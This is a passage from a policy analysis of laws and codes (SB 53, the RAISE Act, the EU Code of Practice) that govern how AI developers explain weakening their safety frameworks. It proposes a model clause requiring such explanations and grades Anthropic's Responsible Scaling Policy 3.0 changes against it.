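| "The law leaves no choice" | Narrowed | The developer must cite the law and make the smallest change that complies |
| Reinterpretation | Open, but needs reasons | A redefined threshold, term or test is a loosening if it allows more than before |
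| Non-enforcement | Mostly open | Failing to apply a commitment for more than a week, or repeatedly, is a loosening |
| Named exemptions | Open for now | Waivers outside the published terms are loosenings, counted together |
| Repeal by a higher body | Open | The duty applies to decisions by a board, parent company or buyer |
| Staff cuts | Mostly open | The developer must report when it lacks the staff or computing power for a commitment |

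## What AI laws and codes require when a safety framework changes

California and the European Union already require some AI developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. None of the three expressly requires developers to give evidence for weakening a framework or to let the public comment first. California's requirement may not cover the policy in which Anthropic promised to pause.

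### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its framework rules apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each company must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, safeguards and outside testing. It must follow the framework and review it at least once a year.

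One of the ten subjects is how the company will update the framework, so the company is legally required to follow its own procedure for making changes. If the framework requires the board to approve every change, making a change without that approval would break the law.

A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification". The Act does not define "material" or set any standard for the justification, so a developer could write one sentence instead of working through the whole checklist from the airbag case. The Act treats loosening and tightening alike and does not require the developer to consult anyone.

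An entry in Anthropic's list of policy versions suggests what a one-sentence justification might look like. It says that Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can compare the old and new wording in a redline, but the entry does not explain what was wrong with the old threshold. If SB 53 applied to that policy, the quoted reason would probably count as a justification. An entry that only announced a new threshold probably would not, because it would give no reason.

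During the 30 days, a developer may also be following a new framework while its website still shows the old one. That might violate other parts of the Act, which require the developer to publish the framework it uses and forbid it from misleading people about whether it is complying. A drafter could avoid the problem by providing that no change takes effect until the developer publishes it.

The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer would clearly violate the ban if it cited tests it never ran to justify removing a filter. It is less clear whether it would be "misleading" to give a true but minor reason and omit the main one.

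Employees could help the attorney general find out about violations. SB 53 protects employees who report them if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A salesperson who heard a customer demand a change to the safety framework would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

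Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The full version is useful to an investigator, but it contains only what the developer chose to write. The Act does not require developers to keep the kind of drafts and messages that revealed how the census question really came about.

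Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on how serious the violation was and can't exceed $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the framework rules cover, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The Act doesn't provide for restoring the old safeguard if the justification turns out to be poor.

California lawmakers had considered stricter requirements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The legislature also dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing SB 53. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of employees' reports, and the state's emergency services office must do the same for safety incidents, but neither has to assess developers' justifications.

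Much will depend on how California applies SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks by letting companies design their own practices and having the government check their claims. The report identifies how detailed frameworks should be as one of the choices to be made. Companies with vaguer frameworks will have to justify fewer changes.

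### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's rule on material modifications almost word for word, including the 30-day deadline and the requirement for a "justification", which neither law defines.

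The Act differs in ways that could matter. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which gives a vague framework less protection. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, that can write rules to implement the law. The office may consider further publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency.

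The office could use that power to define what counts as a justification, for example by requiring developers to publish the test results they relied on and the narrower changes they rejected. A developer might object that such a rule adds to the statute rather than implementing it. Even so, the office is a good place to start for anyone who wants a stronger duty without a new law.

New York's penalties are almost as low as California's. The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The attorney general brings those cases, and private citizens have no right to sue under the Act.

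Illinois lawmakers have advanced a bill with a similar rule on material modifications. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the bill would also require audits.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce those models' "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to write a safety framework and keep it up to date.

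Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must record every update in a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Unlike the American laws, the Code has no exception for immaterial changes, so a developer can't avoid giving a reason by calling a change minor. The signatory must also reassess its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or is not being followed.

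Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, access to the unredacted update within five business days after the company confirms it. The public may see much less, because the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The EU therefore gives an expert regulator more information than California does, but gives the public less.

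Measure 1.3 also requires the framework to remain at least "state of the art". This limits how far a company can loosen its framework, however well it explains the change. But the state of the art depends on what other developers do. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will treat Anthropic's version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If most did, a regulator would find it harder to show that any one company had fallen behind the state of the art.

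Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and must show the Commission in some other way that it does.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can fine companies for breaching the Act but not for breaching the Code. A sparse changelog would weaken a signatory's claim to be complying but would not by itself prove a breach.

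### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories and describe the commitments as voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight.

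The companies agreed on dates in December. By December 31, 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

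None of these dated commitments concerns changes to a safety framework. An auditor could still examine such a change if its contract allowed. For example, the company could ask the auditor to check whether the test results cited to justify loosening the framework exist and support the change. Neither California nor New York requires anyone to check this. The companies are choosing their auditors now, so they could add this task at little cost.

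### The requirements compared

The table includes Anthropic's own rule for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) for comparison.

| Instrument | Trigger | Timing | Content | Reviewer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Material modification | Within 30 days after the change | New text and a justification, both public | Attorney general, if he sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
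| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Material modification | Within 30 days after the change | New text and a justification, both public | Attorney general, if she sues; a state office can write rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU Code | Any update | Access within 5 business days | Full text and a changelog with reasons, for the AI Office | AI Office | Orders and fines under the AI Act |
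| White House Accord | None for framework changes | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | Nothing specific to changes | Auditor and board committee, on compliance generally | None |
| Anthropic's RSP | Any change | By the day it takes effect | New text and a list of differences, both public | Board, after consulting the Trust | None outside the company |

Suppose a developer confirms on Monday, March 1, 2027, that it will immediately stop testing whether its models can help build nuclear weapons. It must give the AI Office the full new framework and the reasons for the change by March 8. Californians and New Yorkers may have to wait until March 31. By then the developer could have released a model without the test, and no one outside the company would have had a right to object beforehand.

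Anthropic's own rule is stricter than the American laws about when the public sees a new version, but weaker about reasons.

### Does a change to a voluntary policy count?

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and kept the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it. A material change to the compliance framework clearly triggers SB 53's duty to publish a justification. A change to the RSP may also trigger it, depending on what counts as the company's "frontier AI framework".

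The Act's definition supports a broad reading. It covers "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and Anthropic describes the RSP as its "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". The California Legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily published "frontier AI frameworks", so it was using the term for documents like the RSP. The Legislature also told courts to interpret the Act liberally.

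But the duty applies to a change in "its frontier AI framework", which most naturally means the one document that the law's previous paragraph required the developer to publish. The penalty clause uses almost the same phrase for a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. If the RSP counted, Anthropic could be fined for breaking a promise that no law required it to make, which would discourage other companies from promising more than the minimum. A court therefore seems more likely to adopt the narrow reading, though it could reasonably decide the other way.

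Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the RSP removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explaining why. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer think these risks likely to cause a catastrophe. SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish its reason within 30 days on the broad reading, but not on the narrow one.

The compliance framework still covers all three risks, according to a summary that Anthropic (2026) updated in July. The framework adds some protection because Anthropic can't drop nuclear risks from it without publishing a justification, whereas it could drop a promise that appears only in the RSP without publishing one.

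Even on the narrow reading, SB 53 has some effect on the RSP. Its ban on false statements covers any claim a developer makes, in any document, about managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic could change the RSP without giving a reason, but it could not lawfully give a false one. If the compliance framework repeats a commitment from the RSP, Anthropic would also have to amend the framework, with a justification, before it could stop keeping that commitment.

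The July summary lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but the December announcement does not. The announcement may have left out a risk that the framework already covered. If Anthropic added it to the framework later, the addition would strengthen the framework, but SB 53 would still require a justification if the change was material. The EU Code requires signatories to assess this risk, which suggests that Anthropic may be using one document for both California and Europe.

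The laws do not require a company to keep its legal and voluntary commitments apart. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a template for a single framework that would satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code. The template includes a changelog and a section on what triggers a reassessment. A developer could add its voluntary promises to such a document, but its lawyers would probably advise against doing so, because the developer would then have to keep those promises or publish a reason for changing them.

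Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would not clearly solve this problem. The company praised SB 53 for preventing developers from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. But the five main elements it listed for a federal law, such as a public framework and whistleblower protections, do not include a duty to explain changes.

SB 53 makes the problem harder to fix because it uses the same term for the document a developer must obey and the document whose changes the developer must explain. A better law would require developers to comply with the framework it mandates, and separately to explain any weakening of a public commitment to reduce catastrophic risk, whatever document contains that commitment. Anthropic could still make voluntary promises without risking a fine for breaking them, but it would have to publish its reasons when it weakened one. This might discourage a few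 promises, though probably not many, since Anthropic already explains most of its changes.

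## Whether reason-giving duties suit private AI developers

California and New York already require AI developers to justify some changes to their safety policies. But American judges worked out what a good explanation contains by reviewing government agencies, and a duty that suits an agency may be unfair to a private company, or may not work for one.

### The case for treating developers like agencies

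Supporters of the duty think a developer's decisions matter more than who owns the developer. If a company removes the protections that stop its model from helping someone make a biological weapon, people who never use its products bear some of the risk. They can't vote against the decision or avoid the risk by choosing another supplier. A government agency that relaxed a rule on the same danger would have to explain why.

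Freeman's *The Private Role in Public Governance* (2000) describes governing as a set of negotiations in which private bodies help make, carry out and enforce policy. It also questions the sharp line administrative law draws between public and private. Safety frameworks fit her description of governing well, since a company wrote the first one and lawmakers built on it. Her *Extending Public Accountability Through Privatization* (2006) argues that privatization can spread public duties instead of weakening them, which she calls "publicization", because companies accept public goals as "the price of access to lucrative opportunities". For example, a company that wants to run a prison might have to agree to give inmates a hearing before punishing them.

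In *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw treats the demand for reasons as central to legitimate government and as the crucial test of whether an agency acts lawfully. He connects it to respect for people's rights and equal citizenship. A supporter of reason-giving duties for companies could extend this by arguing that people exposed to a danger deserve an explanation from whoever created it.

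### The case against

Mashaw's argument, however, is about government. In an article comparing the European Union and the United States, he wrote that the most fundamental function of giving reasons is to create "authentic democratic governance". Jud Mathews, in *Minimally Democratic Administrative Law*, likewise lists reason-giving among the practices defended as ways to reconcile the power of unelected agencies with democracy. Agencies use power that Congress lent them and can make the public obey, whereas Anthropic can't make anyone outside the company obey its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also made its promise to pause voluntarily, and a duty to explain weakened promises would not have applied to a rival that had made none.

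This is a good reason not to copy administrative law wholesale, but companies already have to give reasons in other fields where they exercise no delegated public power. An American lender that refuses someone credit must tell the applicant the specific reasons, or how to get them, and can't simply cite its "internal standards". Congress imposed this duty partly because applicants had no way to detect whether a refusal was discriminatory.

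A duty on AI developers can have a similar basis, because a decision to weaken a safety commitment may hurt outsiders and the company has most of the evidence. That basis supports a narrower duty than the one agencies have, covering safeguards against serious harm to other people but not a chatbot's tone or price. A reviewer also has less reason to defer to a developer than to an agency on how much risk the public should bear, because Congress chose agencies to make policy and no one chose the developer to decide that question. When a choice risks only the company's own money, the reviewer has no reason to interfere.

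### Whether developers would promise less

The easiest way for a developer to avoid explaining a weakened commitment is to make no commitment at all. It could also make a vague one, such as testing its models "regularly" instead of every three months, and then test them once a year without having to revise the commitment. Karnofsky has said he would have written a less ambitious policy if he had expected people to condemn revisions, which suggests that some companies would react this way.

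Still, a duty to explain should deter companies from making promises less than binding them would, because they could change course. Suppose developers make 100 firm safety promises and keep 60 of them for as long as they are useful. If a duty to explain raised the share they keep to 80%, the public would benefit as long as developers still made more than 75 promises. This assumes that all promises are equally valuable, and the duty might deter the most ambitious ones first. But companies have most reason to withhold the promises they expect to break, which are worth less. Nobody has measured either effect for AI developers.

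Lawmakers can make it harder for companies to write vague commitments by requiring detail, as New York does. They could also require companies to include a number or a date where that makes sense, such as how often they test their models. A company might choose an undemanding number, but customers and officials could compare it with its rivals' numbers, and the company would have to explain later weakening it.

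### Compelled speech

In the United States, the First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply to a law requiring a company to publish something. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. If the law concerns commercial speech, such as advertising, a court may use the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), lets the government require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome.

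Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might owe court costs, and the Supreme Court applied a lenient test and held that Ohio could make him disclose this. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that test to a California law that made certain pregnancy clinics tell patients about state-funded services, including abortion. It said abortion was hardly an "uncontroversial" topic. Challengers now argue that many other topics are controversial too, and courts have struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts also disagree about the dangers of AI, so a law that made a developer declare its own change dangerous would be hard to defend.

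The conflict-minerals case, *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, shows how much wording can matter. Congress had told companies to investigate whether minerals in their products financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and some had to state publicly that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2014, and again on rehearing in 2015, the D.C. Circuit struck down the requirement to make that statement because it thought the phrase made companies confess moral responsibility for a war. Companies still had to investigate and report. But the 2015 majority also confined *Zauderer* to advertising and product labels, which would exclude most safety frameworks.

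The most worrying precedent for a duty to justify changes is the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, misinformation and four other kinds of content. The judges accepted that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but thought its "opinions about and reasons for those policies" were different. They applied strict scrutiny and held that the requirement probably failed. They suggested that California might instead have demanded a sample of removed posts without making the company explain the removals.

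The judges did not decide whether California could make companies describe changes to their terms of service. The state could still enforce a separate duty to publish those terms, which X had not challenged on appeal. Goldman (2024) says in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that this duty also has serious constitutional defects.

A year earlier, another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had taken nearly the opposite view of reasons. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), business groups challenged a rule that made companies disclose why they bought back their own shares. Companies sometimes do this because they think the shares are cheap, and sometimes to help executives meet a target that affects their pay. The judges held that a company's reasons were factual and uncontroversial, and that the disclosure requirement satisfied *Zauderer*.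 The decision is less helpful to AI lawmakers than it sounds, because both sides had agreed that the rule concerned commercial speech, and the judges relied on an earlier ruling about social media that the Supreme Court set aside in 2024 on other grounds.

The share buyback rule, which would have required companies to give reasons for their buybacks, failed anyway. According to Paul, Weiss' *Fifth Circuit Gives SEC 30 Days to Remedy Share Repurchase Rule*, the court found that the SEC had not answered comments or properly weighed costs and benefits. The SEC did not fix these problems in time, so the court cancelled the rule.

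A lawsuit over California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, may settle some of this. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, and in March 2026 a trial judge refused. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models, but he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient test and warned that xAI might still win. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the company, now called SpaceXAI, wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny. The appeal was still undecided in July 2026. A broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though a lawyer who helped write a brief opposing the suit expects California to win.

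These rulings suggest how risky different versions of a duty would be.

| What the developer must publish | Constitutional risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The old and new text, with dates | Lowest | It describes the company's own policy |
| Test results behind the change | Low | They are factual and help customers compare models |
| The reasons it acted on, in its own words | Uncertain | Two appeals courts have treated reasons differently |
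| Its opinion on contested topics that the state selects | High | *X Corp.* |
| A warning that the government wrote | High unless the facts are settled | *NIFLA* and the conflict-minerals case |

The safest duty would therefore leave out much of what makes an explanation useful, because test results alone don't show why a developer rejected a narrower change. A drafter could instead ask for the reasons that the decision-makers recorded at the time, which are facts about the past. Asking for a "justification" sounds more like demanding advocacy. Each requirement should also stand alone, so that if a court strikes down the duty to give reasons, the developer must still publish the new text and the test results.

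### Trade secrets and security

In its lawsuit, xAI also objects to revealing how it trains its models. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company calling AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that forcing it to disclose secrets amounts to taking its property.

Explaining why a developer weakened a safety commitment usually requires revealing less than summarizing its training data does. To justify testing less often, a developer might publish how many problems each round of tests found, without describing how it built the model. LawAI, a legal research institute, says that allowing redactions, as SB 53 does, can reduce the risk of property claims, though it may undercut transparency.

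However, the developer decides what to redact and may claim secrecy to hide its weakest evidence. A law could forbid redacting the name of the commitment, the main reason for changing it, and the overall test result. If one of these has to be secret, the regulator could approve the redaction after seeing the full text.

Security is a harder problem because an explanation can do damage. Suppose several companies use the same filter, and one developer drops it after discovering a phrase that gets past it. Publishing the phrase would help people attack the other companies. Software researchers often give a program's maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A developer could similarly say at once that the filter had failed and publish the details later.

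### When nobody rules on the explanation

The last objection is that lawyers will write empty explanations. British company law is a good place to check this. Companies listed in London have long had to follow a corporate governance code or explain why they do not, an arrangement called "comply or explain". The code covers matters such as how many independent directors a board should have. Shareholders, rather than courts, decide whether an explanation is good enough.

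*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. It found that they increasingly followed the governance code, but often gave standard explanations when they did not. An earlier version (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) checked the companies' annual reports against eight provisions and found that average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7% to 91.4%.

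They then sorted the explanations for noncompliance, counting one as genuine if it gave specific, checkable facts about the company, even if the decision made no business sense. GlaxoSmithKline passed by explaining that its executives' longer notice periods came with restrictions that protected its intellectual property. Reuters failed because it said only that it considered appointing a senior independent director "unnecessary at present". Out of every ten departures from the code, companies gave no explanation for about two, an unconvincing one for six and a genuine one for two.

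The closest parallel to an AI developer loosening its framework is a company that followed the whole code and then stopped. Most such companies did not explain why. The researchers found only one that gave a specific reason for a departure that was more than temporary.

The researchers concluded that shareholders paid little attention to companies' explanations. Companies tended to repeat the same poor explanation every year until they complied. The supermarket chain Morrison had no outside directors and barely explained why, and shareholders seem to have tolerated this until its profits fell. In one comparison, companies that complied or gave specific explanations earned annual returns more than 12 percentage points higher than those that explained poorly or not at all. The researchers argued that if investors had read the explanations, they would have traded on this difference until it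 shrank. But the researchers had not adjusted for the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so the difference may have another cause.

Recent reviews are somewhat more encouraging. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, examines the reports of 100 companies each year. The Accountant's *Strides made in corporate governance reporting* describes a review in which many explanations still lacked clarity. FRC (2025) then found that companies were increasingly giving clear explanations specific to their circumstances. But a year later the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) called the quality of explanations "inconsistent". In that sample, 39 companies departed from at least one provision, up from 25 the year before, though this was the first review under a revised code.

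The FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) says that several companies claimed full compliance with the code without disclosing a clear departure from it. The FRC partly blames investors and their advisers, who treat any departure with suspicion and so encourage companies to claim full compliance and write boilerplate. Critics of AI developers could cause the same problem if they treat every weakened commitment as a betrayal, because developers would have more reason to call the change a clarification.

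The British evidence applies imperfectly to AI developers. They write their own frameworks, so they can lower the standard instead of departing from it, whereas the British companies could not rewrite the governance code. But outsiders have fewer AI frameworks to follow, and critics argued over Anthropic's version 3.0 in far more detail than most shareholders discuss a governance statement. Most of those critics, however, can't vote against directors as shareholders can.

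A duty on developers therefore needs a reviewer who can reject an explanation. The reviewer could start with the researchers' test and send back any explanation without a specific, checkable fact. "Testing every six months better suits our needs" would fail, while "The last four quarterly rounds found nothing that the annual round had missed" would pass if it was true. The reviewer would not have to agree with the company, which should make the test easier to defend under the First Amendment. The test is only a minimum, because a lawyer could still satisfy it with a true but trivial fact.

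### Four ways to impose the duty

A legislature could impose the duty by statute, an industry code could include it, or a government could make it a condition of buying a developer's products. A developer could also adopt it voluntarily.

| Method | Whom it covers | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every developer that meets the law's criteria | Fines, and restoration of the old safeguard if the law provides for it |
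| Industry code | Developers that sign | Loss of any legal benefit attached to signing; otherwise only publicity |
| Procurement condition | Developers that sell to the government | Withheld payment or a cancelled contract |
| Voluntary adoption | One developer | Internal discipline, plus any rights the developer gives others by contract |

Of these options, only a statute can bind a developer that refuses to cooperate. It could also let a regulator review the developer's reasons, as the SEC does with stock exchanges, but it is the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. An industry code avoids most of that risk because joining is voluntary, but companies can also leave. The EU's code has more force than a purely private one because it is tied to a law.

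Procurement best fits Freeman's idea of publicization. A health department buying a model for hospitals could require the developer to give 30 days' notice, with evidence, before weakening any of the model's safeguards. The developer could give its reasons privately, and the department could stop paying if it got none. A developer that knowingly lied about something important in order to get paid by the federal government might owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, which also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf.

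A procurement condition that makes developers explain weakened safeguards should cover only the product the government is buying. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the requirement controlled what they said outside the program. A procurement condition also depends on the buyer to enforce it. An agency that badly needs a model may accept a poor explanation for a weaker safeguard, and a later administration can drop the condition.

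A voluntary duty is the weakest kind, since the company that adopted it can abandon it. But a developer can make the duty enforceable by including it in customer contracts. For example, a bank that buys access to a model could have the right to an explanation before a safeguard changes, and the right to end the contract without a fee if it doesn't get one. That would protect the bank, but it would do little for people who aren't customers.

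Lawmakers can combine these methods. A statute could require every large developer to publish the new text, the date and the test results, the disclosures courts are most likely to allow. Government contracts could then require a fuller account of rejected alternatives and internal reasons, which a statute might not be able to compel.

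## A draft duty, tested on real changes to AI safety frameworks

A duty to explain weakened safety commitments can be written in about 200 words. Under the draft below, the published reasons would have been enough for only four of 16 changes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made to their frameworks or to how they applied them. Most of the other changes needed more evidence or a discussion of narrower options, and three had no usable explanation.

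### The model clause

> 1. A developer loosens its safety framework when it does less than the published text requires, or allows itself to do less in future. This includes redefining a term, postponing a date, granting a waiver, or leaving a commitment unapplied for more than a week.
> 2. At least 65 days before a loosening takes effect, the developer must publish:
>    - the old and new text side by side;
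>    - the reasons it acted on, and all the evidence for and against them that it can safely publish;
>    - the narrower changes it considered, and why it rejected them;
>    - who may have relied on the old text, and how it will reduce their losses.
> 3. Anyone may comment for 30 days. The developer must answer every objection that could change its decision.
> 4. An independent panel, with access to all the evidence, must judge whether the developer has met paragraphs 2 and 3. It may not reject a loosening merely because it would have decided differently.
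> 5. The old text binds the developer until the panel accepts the explanation and the 65 days have passed.
> 6. If the old text is causing serious harm, the panel may suspend the harmful part for up to 68 days while the developer follows paragraphs 2 to 4.

| Part | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer can weaken a safeguard without editing the text |
| Old and new text | Readers can see what has gone without relying on the developer's summary |
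| Evidence | Nobody can test a reason without it |
| Alternatives | The airbag repeal failed because the agency ignored an option in its own rule |
| Reliance | Even a justified change can hurt people who needed more warning |
| Timing | 65 days leaves time for comments, answers and a short wait |
| Comment | Outsiders may find a mistake while the developer can still fix it |
| Reviewer | The developer should not grade its own explanation, and the panel should not make its policy |
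| Status meanwhile | The developer gains nothing by explaining itself badly |
| Emergency | Some safeguards turn out to do harm, and 68 days matches the urgent timetable for comment |

The developers published the changes below without the notice, public comment or list of affected people that the clause requires, because nothing obliged them to provide these. The changes would all fail the full clause, so it is more useful to ask whether the reasons, evidence and alternatives the developers did publish would have satisfied the panel.

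A "pass" means that the explanation would satisfy the draft duty, even if it could have been better. "Partial" means that the developer gave a specific reason but left out something important. "Fail" means that it gave no reason, or one that would fit almost any change.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic weakened several commitments at once in February 2026, and a panel should judge each one separately. Otherwise a good reason for one change could lead the panel to accept others that have none.

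In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were also ambiguous. It added that government action had been slow and that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) itself puts most weight on the harm of pausing while rivals continue, which it says would let the least careful developers set the pace and leave the careful ones unable to do safety research.

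Only the argument about rivals directly supports dropping the promise to pause. Ambiguity alone had not made the promise unworkable, because Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Slow government action matters mainly because it leaves rivals free to continue.

The argument about rivals is reasonable, but it is a forecast, and Anthropic published little evidence for it. The company could have estimated how long a pause might last and how much safety research it would lose. A panel could ask for the estimates behind the decision, though it could not demand proof, since nobody can test the forecast by experiment.

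Anthropic did discuss one alternative, which was to define its future safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also kept part of the old promise. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, and if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Zvi points out that this omits the most likely case, in which Anthropic has a strong competitor with worse safety measures.

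Williams and Freund suggest other promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. They think these promises would have burdened Anthropic fairly little. Neither the policy nor the announcement explains why Anthropic left them out, so the explanation is graded "partial".

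Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new policy more favorably than they did at first. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather it revise the policy openly than use the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding only a little risk even when it was adding a lot. Zvi values the old safety levels because Anthropic would at least have had to admit breaking them.

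Anthropic could have kept the pledge and published the circumstances in which it expected to use the exception, which would also have been honest. Candor is a strong reason to remove a pledge if the only alternative is a promise that the company secretly expects to break. Because Anthropic had another option, a panel should have asked why it preferred to remove the pledge before those circumstances arose.

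**Security against governments.** Anthropic had planned to protect its more advanced models from theft by state hackers, roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Version 3.0 drops that promise and only recommends the level for the industry. The company's best evidence for the change is RAND's statement that the fifth level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is good evidence about the fifth level but much weaker about the fourth. A panel would have asked how close the company had got to the fourth level and what stood in the way.

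**Plans for later models.** The old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, and the new one covers only the next level. Anthropic explained that listing specific controls so far ahead was "overly rigid". It now prefers to say what a developer should have to argue about a model's safety. The public lost little, since Anthropic had never clearly defined the higher standards. But the company could have given an example of a listed control that turned out to be wrong and said who decides whether an argument is strong enough.

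**The threshold for automated research.** The previous policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to develop an "affirmative case", an argument that it had made the risk of the model pursuing its own goals acceptably low. Version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only a much higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

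Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that its newest model did not cross the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. This makes the timing look bad, though the company had just published a report on that model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

If a threshold is hard to judge, the obvious remedy is a clearer one. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, but it did not explain why it had removed the existing one. This change fails the draft duty, though the case is close.

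Anthropic removed nuclear, radiological and cyber risks from its safety framework without giving a reason. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, only a capability the company was assessing, so their removal may have mattered less. Zvi guesses that Anthropic dropped them because its models would pass every test. If so, readers needed to know, because that could be a reason for stronger safeguards. Anthropic might have had a good reason for removing each risk, but a panel can't assess a reason the company hasn't given.

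### Anthropic's smaller edits

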